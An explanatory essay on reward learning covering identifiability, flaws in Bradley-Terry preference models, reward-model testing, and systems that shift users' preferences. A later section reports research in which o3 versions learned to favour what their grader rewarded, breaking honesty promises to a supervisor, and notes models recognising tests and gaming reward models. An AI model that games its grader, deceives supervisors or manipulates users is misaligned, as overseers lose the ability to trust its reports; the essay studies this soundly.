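Even if a person always chooses well and researchers have unlimited data, several reward functions may fit her choices. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which differences between reward functions researchers can't detect from each kind of data. Some of these differences don't matter, because a system can safely use either of two reward functions that always make the same action best.

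Other differences start to matter when circumstances change. Suppose an operation has two equally likely outcomes, and a patient's choices show that she values the operation at 50 points. She may value the outcomes at 100 and 0, or at 50 each. If better surgery raises the chance of the first outcome to 90%, the operation becomes worth 90 points if she values the outcomes at 100 and 0, but stays at 50 if she values them equally. Skalse and colleagues prove that for many kinds of data, a reward function learned in one environment may be almost unconstrained wherever the chances of different outcomes change. Asking the patient to compare the two outcomes directly would remove the ambiguity in this example.

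A ranking of outcomes may not be enough either. Suppose the mother had ranked living independently above death, and death above severe disability. Her doctors still couldn't tell whether she would accept a treatment with a 30% chance of independence and a 70% chance of severe disability, because that depends on how much worse than death she considers the disability.

Inconsistent answers can help. If people choose the worse option more often when two options are close in value, how often they choose each one shows how far apart the options are. The Bradley-Terry model, which is standard for training reward models, relies on this assumption.

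Xing shows how the assumption can mislead. Suppose answer A is really worth 2 points, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0, and people compare each pair equally often:

| Comparison | Share who choose the better answer |
|---|---|
| A against B | 60% |
| A against C | 60% |
| B against C | 88% |

The majority is right every time, but the Bradley-Terry model ranks B first because B wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins only 60%. This could happen if C has an obvious flaw that B lacks, while A's advantages are in details that people rarely check. The model treats a close vote as a small difference in value, but people may have missed a large one. More votes of this kind would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Giving people more time or helping them check the details would be better.

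Researchers can narrow down what someone values by making assumptions about how people choose. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that if researchers know how people choose, they can usually identify a reward by observing people pursue it in two suitably different environments. Researchers can also assume what people value and infer what they believe. For example, Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, discuss tennis serves, where we can assume that players want to win.

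*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes giving people's answers less weight where a cognitive bias is likely. This would help if the surgery patient had overestimated the pain, but it would discount a sound decision if she really values comfort. Somebody has to judge which answers are biased, and they can't do that from the answers alone.

### Testing reward models

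Researchers can test reward models in much the same way as they test predictors of patients' choices. They can hold back some choices for testing, question people again, check the models against cases where the preferences are known, and compare different methods.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), researchers asked people to compare pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had asked earlier. One answer in each pair drew on stored information about them. After quality checks, the researchers had usable judgements from 87 people. They trained a model on some participants' clear preferences and tested it on other participants. The model predicted 72.8% of preferences correctly, compared with 55.0% for always choosing the answer without stored information.

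Ten participants repeated some of their comparisons three days later. When they had originally found one answer much better, they preferred it again 73.9% of the time. The researchers describe their model as approaching this figure, but with that retest agreement, the ceiling on a model's accuracy could be as high as 85%. The 73.9% also comes from only 46 comparisons, so it could easily be ten points too high or too low.

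The two features with the most weight in the model were how many more headings one answer had than the other and how much longer it was. People may value well-organised, detailed answers, or they may use headings and length as a quick sign of quality when they don't read closely. Both explanations fit their choices. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving both answers the same layout, or by asking people to choose again after using the answers.

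*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) treats agreement between different people as the upper limit on a model's accuracy. Pairs of experts agreed on which of two reports was better 71.4% of the time, and the model was 65.7% accurate. The paper concludes that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous cases. But a model can match individual experts more often than they match one another, for the same reason that it can exceed a person's retest agreement. Experts may also disagree because they want different things, and a personalised model could learn those differences.

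Retesting can show that some ratings barely reflect a preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked in two RLHF datasets for people who had rated the same or similar material more than once. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. When people rated the harmfulness of two requests that meant the same thing, their ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

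These inconsistencies could change what a system learns. For 18.6% of requests, removing the least consistent people reversed the majority's verdict on whether the request was harmful, usually making the ratings more severe. The new verdicts aren't necessarily better. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 will look very consistent, so the filter may favour severe raters as well as careful ones.

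Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that retesting doesn't detect differences in how people interpret a word. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both could answer consistently for years, and a reward model could predict their answers perfectly, even if the developer meant something else by the word.

Cases with known preferences avoid this problem, but they can be too easy. For *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote two answers to each of 2,830 questions, one that met a list of criteria for the user and one written to avoid them. Without any information about the user, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the answer that met the criteria 72–76% of the time, depending on the topic.

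This resembles the stranger who could match most patients' answers without knowing the patients. Human reviewers gave the answers that met the user's criteria an average helpfulness rating of 4.9 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the others, so a model could do fairly well by choosing the generally better answer. Gemini 3 Flash may also have had an advantage because it wrote the answers. Adding users' raw histories generally made the reward models less accurate, so their errors were not simply due to a lack of personal data.

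Checking one automatic judge against another can mislead too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose the answer that used their stored information in 45.0% of the clear cases. GPT-5.2 chose it in 67.2%, and a separate reward model, when given the same information, chose it in 81.1%. A developer who checked these two judges only against each other would have overestimated how much people wanted personalised answers.

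### When a system learns to pass the check

Developers train AI systems to score highly on reward models, which predict which answers people will choose. A reward model that strongly favours headings may predict people's choices well among ordinary answers. But a chatbot trained to maximise its score could learn to add headings everywhere, including where they make answers worse. The reward model's accuracy on the original answers would then be little evidence of its accuracy on the new ones.

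Ma and colleagues tested how well accuracy on their benchmark predicts the quality of answers when developers use a reward model in this way. They ranked six reward models by accuracy and by the quality of the answers systems produced with them. The rank correlation was 0.26 when the reward model picked the best of 16 answers and 0.37 when they used it for training. These correlations were higher than those for the two earlier benchmarks they tried, but too weak to support their claim that accuracy is "a faithful predictor" of results. Another language model graded the answers against the same criteria, so the users never judged whether the answers were what they wanted.

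A more capable system may learn to work out what its grader rewards, where the grader is the automated process that scores its answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, such a system behaves exactly like one that follows their intentions. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by making them conflict:

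1. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training.
2. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing tasks, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. They trained another copy on documents that reversed these preferences.
3. They gave every copy coding tasks that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest with a supervisor.

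| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when they said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version chose what the grader favored in both cases, and the gap between the two cases grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. If it had followed the leaders' preferences, it would have broken its promise less often in the first case. These versions had no safety training, so the figures don't show how released models behave. Højmark and colleagues found the same trend in tests of coding style, although its strength varied between tests.

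High scores on new questions can stop being good evidence that a model has learned what someone values. Holding back questions prevents a model from passing by memorising the answers, but a model that can work out what graders want will do well on new questions too. A test in which graders and users want different things can also fail if the model recognises that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that sided with users because it reasoned that graders would reward this. They used invented documents, rather than stating the grader's preferences in the prompt, partly to make the test harder to recognise.

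### When a system changes the answers

A system that people use every day can change what they want, and so make its own predictions come true. The unconscious mother's case is different because a P4 can affect what happens to her but not what she wanted before her stroke.

Suppose 60 out of 100 people would refuse an operation, and a system predicts refusal for all of them, matching 60% of their answers. If it then persuades 30 of the other 40 to refuse, its match rate rises to 90%, though its model of their values has not improved. Researchers could detect this by recording everyone's answers before the system speaks to them, and by randomly assigning some people not to use it.

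Anyone validating the model would still have to decide which answers should count, as with patients whose values change during an illness, because the earlier answers may rest on wrong information and the later ones may result from manipulation. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish manipulation from permissible changes in what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines the difficulty of choosing any goal for a system when people's preferences can legitimately change.

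*Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, relative to how they would have developed under a baseline. The baseline might be minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. This could prevent a system from steadily reshaping its users, but a strict limit would also block some good advice. For example, if the surgery patient overestimated the pain, a doctor could change her decision in one conversation by telling her the truth.

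Armstrong and Mindermann instead define overriding someone's preferences by its result, as putting her in a situation where her own actions serve her reward function badly. This definition would allow the doctor's honest explanation, but nobody can apply it without already knowing what the person wants. A chatbot that persuades the patient to have the operation has helped her if she values long life and overridden her preferences if she values comfort, and her past choices are consistent with either value.
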